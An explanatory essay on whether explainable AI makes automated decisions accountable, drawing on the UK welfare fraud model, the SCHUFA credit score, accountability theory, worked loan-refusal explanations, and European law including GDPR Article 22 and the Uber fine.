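# Does explainable AI make automated decisions more accountable and open?

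## What counts as an explanation, and what counts as accountability?

Explainable AI is a family of methods that show people why a computer model produced a particular output. Much of the interest in these methods comes from automated decision systems. These systems make decisions about people, or produce scores or recommendations on which decisions are based. Banks use them to score loan applicants, welfare departments use them to flag suspicious claims, and some American judges consult them before setting bail. People who get an unfavourable result want to know why. Many lawmakers and companies also assume that an organisation that can explain its system's outputs will have to answer for them. But people use the words "explanation" and "accountability" loosely.

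### Two systems in use

Universal Credit is the main British welfare payment for people of working age with little or no income. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment can ask for an advance. In 2024/25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances, worth £0.8 billion. According to DWP's official record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a machine-learning model uses live data from the claim to calculate the probability that a request is fraudulent. The model refers high-risk requests to a DWP employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines each one. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes a control group of other requests in with the high-risk ones to guard against staff bias.

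The other system is the credit score produced by SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau that holds data on more than 68 million people, as Hesse (2026) reports in *Neuer Schufa-Score*. SCHUFA describes its new score, which runs from 100 to 999, as the sum of the points a person gets on twelve criteria. According to the law firm PwC Legal, someone with no defaults, collection proceedings or insolvency on file gets 264 points for that. SCHUFA does not lend money itself. A bank, phone company or online shop requests the score and decides whether to do business with the person. In an undated notice, *are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA said that about a quarter of its client companies had moved to the new score. The rest may keep using the older scores for their industry until the end of 2028.

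An automated decision system involves a developer who builds it, a deployer who uses it, an overseer who reviews its output and may overrule it, an affected person about whom the decision is made, and a regulator who supervises some or all of the others. DWP both develops and deploys its model. Its employee is an odd overseer, because they can overrule a model whose involvement DWP hides. In the German case, SCHUFA develops the score and the bank deploys it, and the bank generally needs its supervisory authority's approval before it can switch to the new score. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them may therefore have to ask both the bank, which made the decision, and SCHUFA, which calculated the score.

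DWP insists that its model makes no decisions because a human always makes them. Busuioc (2020) observes in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that public-sector algorithms likewise mostly inform human decisions and seldom replace them. Anyone who examines such a decision therefore has to look into both how the model arrived at its output and what the human did with that output. An explanation of the model covers only the first.

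### Accountability

The word "accountability" began in bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required landholders to give a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. The roles have since reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to give the account. Mark Bovens tells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), partly to show how much the word's meaning has changed. It has become a term of praise that can stand for efficiency, fairness, integrity or good government in general, and is so vague that nobody can check whether an organisation has it.

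Bovens proposes a narrow definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior, or even a journalist. It need not be the actor's boss, as when a ministry answers to a court.

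Account-giving has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did and, if something has gone wrong, adds explanations and justifications. Its obligation to do so may be a legal duty or something softer, such as the expectation that a minister will face the press. The forum then questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and finally passes judgment.

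Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some consider an actor accountable once it has reported to a forum, justified its conduct and debated with the forum. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information, though the forum need not impose one. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without being able to punish anyone formally. Consequences can include a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or a ruined public image. The stricter definition is more useful for automated decision systems because, under the looser one, a company could count as accountable by publishing an explanation and replying to complaints, regardless of what it did about them.

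DWP has had to answer to several forums about its model. One is the Public Accounts Committee, a group of members of parliament who examine government spending. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that DWP's most senior official wrote to the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. The saving came from about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected after review. The committee's chair used the case to tell departments that they must be open about machine learning if they want public trust. Another forum is the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, which took up concerns that DWP's use of the model discriminated against certain nationalities. It sought assurances from DWP and closed the matter with no further action, according to IMA's *DWP's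 fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Even that can count as accountability under Bovens's definition, if the watchdog could have acted on bad answers.

The individual claimant is in a weaker position. She can appeal against a refusal in the ordinary way, but that appeal concerns the employee's decision, and DWP has no separate appeal process for the model. The employee could not tell her about the model's part in it, because the employee does not know why they received the request.

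Private companies also answer to forums, such as courts. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases about how fully SCHUFA must explain its scoring and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports.

### Openness, and two things one can be open about

Openness, or transparency, is how much outsiders can learn about which systems an organisation uses, how they work and how well they perform. Bovens distinguishes it from accountability, though people often treat the two as synonyms. He argues that open government gives forums information they need, but publishing information does not by itself make the actor answer to anyone in particular. Busuioc applies this point to algorithms and calls transparency necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

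Accountability is also possible without openness. A regulator might inspect a lender's model in private, find a fault and fine the lender. The lender would have answered for its conduct, but the public would have learned almost nothing. So "necessary" has to mean that the forum, here the regulator, needs information, not that everybody does.

An explanation of a single decision gives the affected person the reasons for the outcome of her case, while disclosure about the system as a whole covers its purpose, data, error rates and effects on different groups. DWP's record is disclosure about the system. According to the record, the model finds fraud risk about three times as effectively as a random sample would, and its high-risk requests, once staff approve them, typically take one day longer to pay than requests approved automatically. The record contains nothing about the individual request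 of a claimant whom DWP has turned down.

Yet some faults appear only in the figures for the whole system. DWP's fairness assessment, which Trendall describes, found that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. Claimants aged 35 and over were also more likely to be referred, although those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it. No claimant could have discovered this from an explanation of her own case, however good, because the fault shows only when thousands of people are compared. The whole-system figures are also incomplete, because DWP holds too little data to test for most of the characteristics that discrimination law protects. Age was the only one it could measure fully.

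### Why systems are hard to see into

In a 2016 article, *How the machine 'thinks'*, the technology researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, or reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results.

One cause of opacity is deliberate secrecy, as when a company protects its model from competitors or a public body fears that people will game it. DWP withheld 17 fields of its record, including the model's architecture and details of the data behind it, and says fraudsters could use the information. In *Schufa*, Schaaf (2026) writes that how SCHUFA calculated its scores was a closely guarded trade secret in Germany for years, and that the company has had to disclose what influences a score most only since 20 November 2026.

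Another is lack of technical skill. Most affected people, and most judges, do not have the training to read code or a statistical model, so publishing a fraud model's code would not help the average claimant.

The last is the complexity of the model. Some machine-learning models combine so many inputs in so many ways that their own developers cannot follow a result from start to finish. Burrell also points out that such a model adjusts to whatever mathematical patterns fit the data, and these need not correspond to any reason a person would recognise.

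Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A court or legislature can order a secretive organisation to disclose information. An expert can read the model for people who lack the skill. Explainable AI mainly addresses complexity, but it also helps with lack of skill when it puts results into plain terms. It can do nothing about secrecy, because the organisation that holds the model also decides whether to run the method and who sees the results.

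SCHUFA's new credit score is a useful test case because it is simple to calculate, by adding up twelve numbers. The company calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, collected complaints from people whose rating had fallen from very good to "good", "acceptable" or lower, although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One of them found the drop neither transparent nor justified. Because these are complaints and not survey results, they do not show how common the problem is. The complaint about justification still matters, because a person can know exactly how many points she lost and still want to know why she should have lost them.

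Making one score simpler also does not change the others. Hesse, citing an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reports that SCHUFA offers lenders a separate mortgage score and gives some large clients extra data from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replies that it never promised to offer only one score.

### One refused loan, explained several ways

An invented lender makes it easier to see what the different kinds of explanation contain. Its formula is:

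Score = 300 + 4 × income (in thousands of euros a year) − 60 × missed payments + 10 × years at current address

The lender approves anyone with 400 points or more. An applicant earns 30,000 euros, has one missed payment on file and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 300 + 120 − 60 + 20 = 380, so the lender refuses her.

This formula is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow how the inputs become the output. Anyone who has the formula and the applicant's three figures can redo the sum. Disclosing how the system works is therefore almost the same as explaining a single decision, because once the lender publishes the formula, every applicant who knows which figures the lender used can work out her own case.

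She may still want to know which of the three inputs led to her refusal. A feature attribution is an explanation that divides responsibility for the output among the inputs. It needs a point of comparison, often the average applicant. Suppose the average applicant earns 35,000 euros, has 0.5 missed payments and has spent six years at the same address, for a score of 470 points. The refused applicant scored 90 points less, and the difference breaks down as follows.

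| Input | Applicant | Average | Points per unit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 35 | +4 | −20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −60 | −30 |
| Years at address | 2 | 6 | +10 | −40 |

Her short stay at the address counts most against her only when she is compared with the average. If she is instead compared with somebody who earns 25,000 euros, has no missed payments, has spent three years at one address and scores 430, the attributions become +20 for her income, −60 for the missed payment and −10 for her short stay. Her income now counts in her favour, and the missed payment counts most against her. Both sets of attributions are correct, but a lender that reports only one has chosen which comparison to explain.

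A counterfactual explanation describes how an applicant's inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to change, without comparing her to the average applicant. She was 20 points short. An income 5,000 euros higher would have given her those points, as would two more years at her address, or 2,500 euros and one more year combined. Without the missed payment, she would have had 440 points, well above the threshold. There are endlessly many such explanations, so somebody has to choose which to give her.

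The two kinds of explanation can point to different inputs. Years at the address has the largest attribution in the table, but removing the missed payment would raise her score the most. The attribution compares her with the average applicant, who has half a missed payment, while the counterfactual starts from her own record.

The lender can read all of this directly from such a simple formula. If it used a model with thousands of interacting rules instead, it would need a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced afterwards by a separate method. Such a method might repeatedly alter the applicant's figures slightly, rerun the model and record how the score changes. The result can look just like the table above, but it comes from outside the model and may not match what the model computed.

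If the applicant accepts that the decision was correct, she can seek recourse, which means changing her circumstances to obtain a better one. Following the counterfactuals about income and address, she could look for better-paid work, or stay where she is for two years, and apply again. The counterfactual about the missed payment is poor advice, since she cannot go back and pay on time.

Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong or unlawful in order to have it reversed. For that purpose, the missed payment may be the most useful thing the lender tells her, because she can check it. Disputing the facts is the simplest challenge. If the missed payment belonged to another customer with the same name, her true score was 440 and the lender should have given her the loan. She might also object to the formula, because awarding ten points for every year at an address disadvantages anyone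 who has recently arrived in the country. She could argue that the lender has no good reason for the rule, or that it amounts to unlawful discrimination. Neither the table nor the counterfactuals include the lender's reason, but under Bovens's definition the lender would have to justify the rule as well as explain how it calculated her score.

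## Why would an explanation make anyone more accountable?

Suppose that the missed payment in the example above did belong to another customer. The lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of one missed payment. She knows that she has always paid on time, so she complains to an ombudsman, who orders the lender to correct its file and reconsider. The explanation has helped to hold the lender to account, but only because five things were true:

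1. The explanation was faithful, meaning that it matched what the system computed.
2. It reached somebody who understood it.
3. It let that person see whether the decision was wrong or unlawful.
4. That person had a forum to go to.
5. The forum could impose a remedy.

The argument needs all five conditions. If the lender's model had marked her down for her postcode but the explanation had named the missed payment, she would have corrected her file and been refused again. If the ombudsman could only have expressed regret, she would still have had no loan, even with a good case. Even if each condition held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the conditions are not independent, because someone with a good lawyer is more likely both to understand an explanation and to get a hearing, while someone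 without one may fail at several points.

Requiring explanations could also help when nobody complains, because people who expect to have to give reasons may decide more carefully.

### Who has made the argument

The American law professor Danielle Citron made an early version of this argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008), which examines the computer systems that American states used to grant and end welfare benefits. Colorado's system had caseworkers ask whether homeless applicants for food stamps were "beggars", a question that neither federal nor state policy called for. An applicant who lost her benefits could not tell whether a caseworker had entered a false answer or a programmer had in effect written a new rule, because the system kept no record of the steps behind its decisions. American constitutional law generally entitles such people to notice and a hearing. Citron argues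 that notice is of little use without the evidence and reasoning behind the decision, and that a hearing does little to help if the hearing officer presumes that the computer is right. To counter that presumption, known as automation bias, she would require hearing officers to state how far they relied on the computer.

The obvious objection is cost. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing her interest, and the errors that extra procedure would prevent, against the expense to the government. Paying an expert to decipher benefits software will usually fail that test. Citron replies that courts would be undercounting the benefit, because a software fix carries over to every later case at almost no cost. Suppose the expert costs $40,000 and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. The expense is hard to justify for her case alone, but if the same flaw would deprive 500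 other people of $3,000 each, another $1.5 million is at stake.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that, to be useful in law, an explanation must let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced or determined the output. An observer might want to know the main factors in a decision, whether changing one of them would have changed the result, or why two similar people got different results. For example, a bank may properly consider income, but it would look suspect if income counted heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for a similar one.

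None of this requires reading the model's code. An investigator can resubmit a loan application with only the applicant's race changed and see whether the answer changes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also define faithfulness in a way a regulator could measure. They treat the explanation as a simple rule that makes its own predictions. It is faithful for a given applicant if it predicts the model's output both for her actual details and for slightly altered ones. A regulator could then require explanations to pass this check in a set share of cases. Their paper also helps expose a gap in the race test. A model can reconstruct race or sex from data such as shopping habits, and changing the applicant's stated race would not reveal that.

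Doshi-Velez and colleagues set stricter conditions for when anyone owes an explanation. The decision must affect someone other than the decision-maker, there must be reason to suspect an error, and knowing about the error must be useful. If nothing can be done about the harm, they don't think the burden of explaining it is justified. They therefore require that a remedy be possible before anyone can demand an explanation, whereas the chain above requires a remedy after the explanation. Requiring grounds for suspicion is a problem for the affected person, who may need the explanation in order to suspect an error. American law eases this problem in areas such as employment and housing, where statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can be enough to require an explanation from the decision-maker.

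Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose counterfactual explanations to help a person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or seek recourse by changing her circumstances. A counterfactual helps her contest the decision by narrowing down which data to check. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items of data about her, and she would otherwise have to check them all.

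Only contesting a decision requires the whole chain. A person who seeks recourse can act on a counterfactual without a forum and without the lender having to justify anything to her. Even a person who contests a decision may find the explanation less useful than she hoped. Wachter and colleagues point out that if a human then decides the case afresh and ignores the algorithm, the reasons for the original output have no practical effect on the new decision. They also concede that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to test a system for racial bias.

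The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation because people need to be able to speak up for their own interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that this includes using a system's rules to reach one's goals and holding someone to account afterwards for mistakes or unfairness. On this view, an explanation has value even if it doesn't change the final results, because it matters that people could influence those results themselves.

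All these versions assume that a person who sees how a decision was made can tell whether it was a good one. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to let people make that assessment. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) doubt that an explanation of the model is enough. People usually rely on intuition to judge whether the way a model works is reasonable. A missed payment sounds like a sensible ground for refusing a loan. But suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because its model found that people who apply at two in the morning repay less often. The explanation accurately describes the model and she understands it, but she can't tell whether the rule is sound. Companies often value machine learning because it finds patterns that people can't assess by intuition. Selbst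 and Barocas accept that an explanation of the model could satisfy existing law, but they argue that judging whether the rule is defensible also requires knowing how and why the developers built the model as they did.

### Does having to give reasons make people careful?

Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, predicts that if judges require explanations from American government agencies, agency heads will insist on explainable AI because they expect to be sued. A few judgments could then change how an agency handles thousands of cases that never reach a court. Deeks also expects judges who use risk scores in sentencing to want explanations for themselves, since they must give reasons for a sentence and risk reversal on appeal.

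Yet an agency could install explanation software, file the output and go on deciding as before. Its decisions would become more careful only if someone read the explanations and acted on them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that having to explain decisions can make them worse as well as better. An official may reject the best option for one that is easier to defend. American law excuses juries from giving reasons partly because of a similar worry that jurors who had to answer to the public would favour popular verdicts over legally correct ones.

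Having to explain decisions also does less to make officials careful if nobody who reads the explanations can act on them, because officials then have little to fear from giving bad reasons. A forum that rarely imposes a remedy may still encourage care, provided officials believe that it might impose one.

### Isn't accuracy enough?

Buijsman discusses several philosophers who reject the demand for explanations, at least where a system is accurate enough. Alex London argues that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understands, and that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one could leave diseases undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan argues that figures on how a system treats different groups are enough to uncover discrimination. DWP's figures on nationality support her argument.

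Buijsman answers the critics on their own terms, by looking at results. The person who makes the final decision often relies too little on a model's good advice or too much on its bad advice, so the model's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions. Organisations also have to correct their mistakes. A claimant may accept every fact in her file and still want to challenge the reasoning, but she can only do that if she has seen it. Buijsman concedes that an argument from results gives no reason to reject an opaque system if it produces better final decisions than an explainable one.

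He proposes that someone must be able to explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the model. He argues that organisations should therefore avoid systems that give a person a ready-made answer to check, and use opaque AI only in ways that leave the person to reach a decision for their own reasons. DWP's arrangement for benefit advances partly fits this proposal, because the employee sees no risk rating and so has to base any refusal on something they found in the claim. But the claimant cannot learn from those reasons why the model sent her request to an employee in the first place.

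### Seeing a system and controlling it

The technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object that seeing a system is not the same as governing it. As Pamuk reports in *Beyond Transparency*, they argue that transparency can achieve little against the powerful if citizens cannot sanction officials. A defender of explanations can accept this, because a forum and a remedy are already separate conditions in the argument. The objection does count against laws and company policies that require an explanation but provide nothing else.

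Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, adds that disclosure can create new power, because lay people cannot use technical details until an expert has selected and translated them. Governments often hire those experts from the companies that build the systems. One Pennsylvania county uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score the risk to children whom callers report. The county published much of the tool's data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagreed about racial bias. One evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the scores, and staff had reduced these disparities by distrusting the scores. Pamuk objects that the dispute stayed among academics, and that officials never had to defend their aims in public before the families most affected.

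### Checking a system without understanding it

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that outsiders can verify that a system follows its rules without understanding how it works. The invented lender could, for instance, deposit a sealed copy of its formula with an auditor before taking any applications. The auditor could later confirm that each score came from that formula without telling applicants anything about it.

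Doshi-Velez and colleagues agree that proof can sometimes replace explanation. People trust encryption because mathematicians have proved things about it, and they accept a lottery as fair because it follows a set procedure, although nobody can say why a particular number came up. Statistical evidence can also replace explanation. If an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, nobody needs an explanation of each landing. Sometimes the law doesn't require reasons either. Under American product liability law, a person hurt by a badly designed product can recover damages without anyone examining how the manufacturer reached its decision.

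So some kinds of accountability do not require explanation. But verification works only when somebody can state the rule exactly, and it assumes that both the rule and the data are correct. The auditor would confirm that an applicant with one missed payment scores 380 points, but would not discover that the payment was somebody else's. Statistics cannot show who was at fault in a particular case. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider explanation most useful where nobody has fully specified the goal and the inputs may be wrong, as is often the case in lending and welfare administration.

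### Who gets the blame?

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) make the more damaging objection that post-hoc explanations could weaken accountability. They describe two ways such explanations could draw blame away from the designers.

An explanation may lead people to blame the algorithm itself. People blame those who seem to act for reasons and seem capable of having acted otherwise. A system that gives reasons for its decisions can appear to meet both conditions, which draws attention away from the company that built it. An explanation may also shift blame onto the affected person. A counterfactual tells her what she could have done differently, so a refusal starts to look like her own failure, although she has no control over the model or over which counterfactual she receives. Lima and colleagues add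 that, because they are closest to the harm, the organisations and staff who use a system may also take blame that belongs to its designers. Designers could encourage all of this, since they choose what the explanations contain.

Pamuk has a related worry about the state. If a child protection system told parents what they must change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house, they would have little choice but to obey, and they could not question whether the advice made sense. The advice might well enable them to get the result they wanted, but it would also give the state more power over how they live.

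The evidence for blame-shifting is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm, including one in which they blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. They don't cite an experiment that compares blame with and without an explanation, but infer the effect of explanations from the general psychology of blame. Public blame also doesn't decide who must answer to a court. For Busuioc, the actors who owe an account are always human, namely the providers of a system and the public bodies that adopt it. Lima and colleagues anticipate this reply, warning that a law too far from public opinion may provoke a backlash and that public opinion shapes which laws politicians pass.

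They would keep explanations, but want legislation to set the duties of designers, deployers and affected people before a system goes into use, so that nobody can shift those duties to someone else later. They also prefer interpretable models, which keep attention on the choices developers made while building them. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, also recommend interpretable models where they are appropriate, and call explainable AI "fool's gold" for lawmakers who want transparency. They admit that an interpretable model may be less accurate, in medicine for example. The blame objection shows a gap in the five conditions, which require a forum but do not say who has to appear before it.

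### Justifying one decision or the whole system

Pamuk's main argument is that reasons for single decisions, even good ones, are the wrong thing for the public to ask for. People can ask why a person got her result, why the decision rule is as it is, why the system has its particular target, how well its developers trained it to meet that target, and how it affects society. Counterfactuals and technical disclosure address the first two questions. Pamuk wants officials to defend the target, the training and the social effects in terms that ordinary citizens can judge, and calls this a system-level justification.

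In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, so that it could revoke the visas of apparent supporters. A student given a counterfactual explanation might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted a certain phrase. Other students would then delete that phrase, but nobody would have learned whether the policy was defensible. Pamuk would want the government to state how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used to train the system, and how many mistaken revocations it would accept to avoid missing one real sympathiser.

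In 2020, the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign A-level grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. Officials had to explain the results, and said they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep each year's results in line with the past. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. Pamuk says the explanations let the public trace the unfair pattern to particular choices. They probably helped, but hundreds of thousands of students had also received their grades at the same time and could compare them, which people refused a loan or a benefit advance cannot easily do.

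According to Pamuk, the A-level algorithm broke no law, so a court applying only existing rules would have found nothing to correct. Pamuk therefore distinguishes accountability to established legal standards from accountability to a public that may set the standards itself. An algorithm that creates new winners and losers resembles a new tax or welfare rule, which citizens in a democracy may reject as unfair even if it is legal.

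Buijsman answers that information about the system as a whole lets people protest against the system but does not help them challenge a single decision. A lender might convince the public that its formula is fair and still refuse an applicant because of someone else's missed payment. The applicant needs the reasons for her own refusal, while the public needs the justification for the formula. Pamuk also acknowledges that a justification empowers nobody without an attentive public and a working way to sanction officials. A system-level justification therefore depends on a forum and a remedy, just as an individual explanation does.

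### Which premises can anyone test?

Researchers can test faithfulness by checking whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. They can test understanding by asking people to predict the model's output in a new case. To find out whether explanations reveal wrong decisions, they can plant errors and compare how many people catch them with and without an explanation. They can consult statutes, complaint files and court judgments to find out whether affected people have a forum and whether it can give them a remedy.

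It is hard to show that a duty to explain makes organisations more careful, because those that give reasons may have been more careful to begin with. In an experiment, researchers can tell some participants in advance that they will have to justify their decisions, but cannot easily reproduce an agency's fear of being sued.

Vredenburgh's argument implies that people are owed reasons even when those reasons would not change their result. Experiments cannot settle whether that is right, or what standard of fairness a lender or a government ought to meet. This also limits the experiments on planted errors. Because a researcher has to know the right answer before planting a wrong one, these experiments work best for false data and faulty predictions. They cannot show whether an explanation would help someone recognise an unjust rule that works as its designers intended.

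## What does the law require to be explained?

In the European Union, the applicant whom the invented lender refused could rely on data protection law, consumer credit law and eventually the AI Act. In the United States, she could rely on two credit laws from the 1970s, which apply whether a computer or a bank manager refused her. Some of these laws stop applying once a human takes a real part in the decision, so an organisation can escape a duty to explain by changing its procedure without changing its software.

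### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Organisations may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

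Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask an organisation whether it makes such decisions about her. If it does, she can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. National data protection authorities enforce both articles and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. The person can also go to court.

Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, wrote in 2016 that it does. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that December that the GDPR contains no such right. They noted that the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. Legislators had removed the right from the binding text. Wachter and her colleagues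 also read Article 15 as covering how a system works in general, partly because it refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that people receive the information before any decision is made.

On that reading, the invented lender could tell the applicant only that it considers income, missed payments and years at the current address. It would not have to tell her that her missed payment lowered her score by 60 points.

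Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that people should focus less on the label "right to explanation" and more on the purpose of the GDPR's wording. They considered information meaningful if it helps a person exercise her rights, such as contesting a decision, which is hard to do without knowing the basis for it. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help much even if it existed, because people harmed by an algorithm generally want action rather than an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation binds national courts, largely settled the legal question in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data.

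The word "solely" in Article 22 left another gap. A credit bureau could say that it only supplies a score, and the bank could say that it makes its own decision. When an applicant who had been refused a bank loan asked SCHUFA about their score, the bureau disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights and argued that its clients made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, argued that only the bank made the decision. The Court reasoned that applicants would then have no right to a proper explanation from SCHUFA, and could not get one from the bank because it did not have the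 information.

The ruling leaves room for argument about how strongly a lender must draw on a score. It would also do little for somebody in the position of the British benefit claimant. DWP's employee sees no risk rating, so it is hard to argue that they drew strongly on one when they refused her, even though the model decided whose request they would check. (Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but amended its own version of Article 22 in 2025.)

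PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the Dutch data protection authority proposed guidance in March 2025 requiring that human reviewers have real power to overrule the algorithm and do so when warranted. In April 2026 the authority followed this with a draft on the right to an explanation. Its survey had just found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

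### What Uber was fined for

In August 2026 the same authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000. According to the authority's summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings fell too low. It closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. Uber has since stopped the practice. It has appealed, and there is no final judgment.

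The complaint came from 171 French drivers, through a human rights organisation, and reached CNIL, the French regulator, in 2020. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the suspensions counted as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore shows the possible penalty for leaving humans out, but says much less about the penalty for explaining badly. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority did not say how much of the sum was for the lack of information. CNIL notes that in an earlier decision from the same complaint, the Dutch authority had fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers. That is closer to a penalty for poor information alone, though it is only one case.

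Uber rejects the decision. A spokesperson quoted by Euronext said that Uber's policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. Uber also says that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority has published no total.

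The drivers waited six years for this result, and the fine does not compensate them. Some other drivers did better by suing. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 to drivers from Britain and Portugal for not being transparent about automated dismissals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The penalty grew by €4,000 for each further day Uber failed to comply.

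PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023, and that by May 2026 courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the value of all GDPR fines. Regulators can also issue orders. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld one against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

Article 22, the basis for the Uber fine, may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company may fully automate a decision even where a human could have made it. The proposal was still pending when the Dutch authority fined Uber.

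### Newer European rules for credit and high-risk AI

Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has given EU borrowers a separate right. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) explains that this right applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for a human to step in and for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part. She can then give her view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The invented lender could no longer avoid explaining its score by having a clerk sign each refusal.

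*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act extends a similar idea beyond credit. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for recruitment, creditworthiness, public benefits, policing and migration. An affected person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

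Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide a right to an explanation. A refused borrower will therefore usually rely on the GDPR or the credit directive. Article 86 matters more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after looking at an AI ranking, because the recruiter's involvement may take the case outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Article 86 still covers such a case, but it does not give the applicant a right to contest the rejection.

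It is hard to say when the Article 86 right to an explanation begins. The Act originally set 2 August 2026, but a law of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a company could argue that it owes no explanation until the classification rules apply. A rejected candidate could reply that anybody can already read the list in Annex III. Her argument is reasonable, but Article 86 will probably be of little use before December 2027.

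The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. Several member states had not yet named their authorities when FPF reviewed the law, so it was unclear who would enforce it there.

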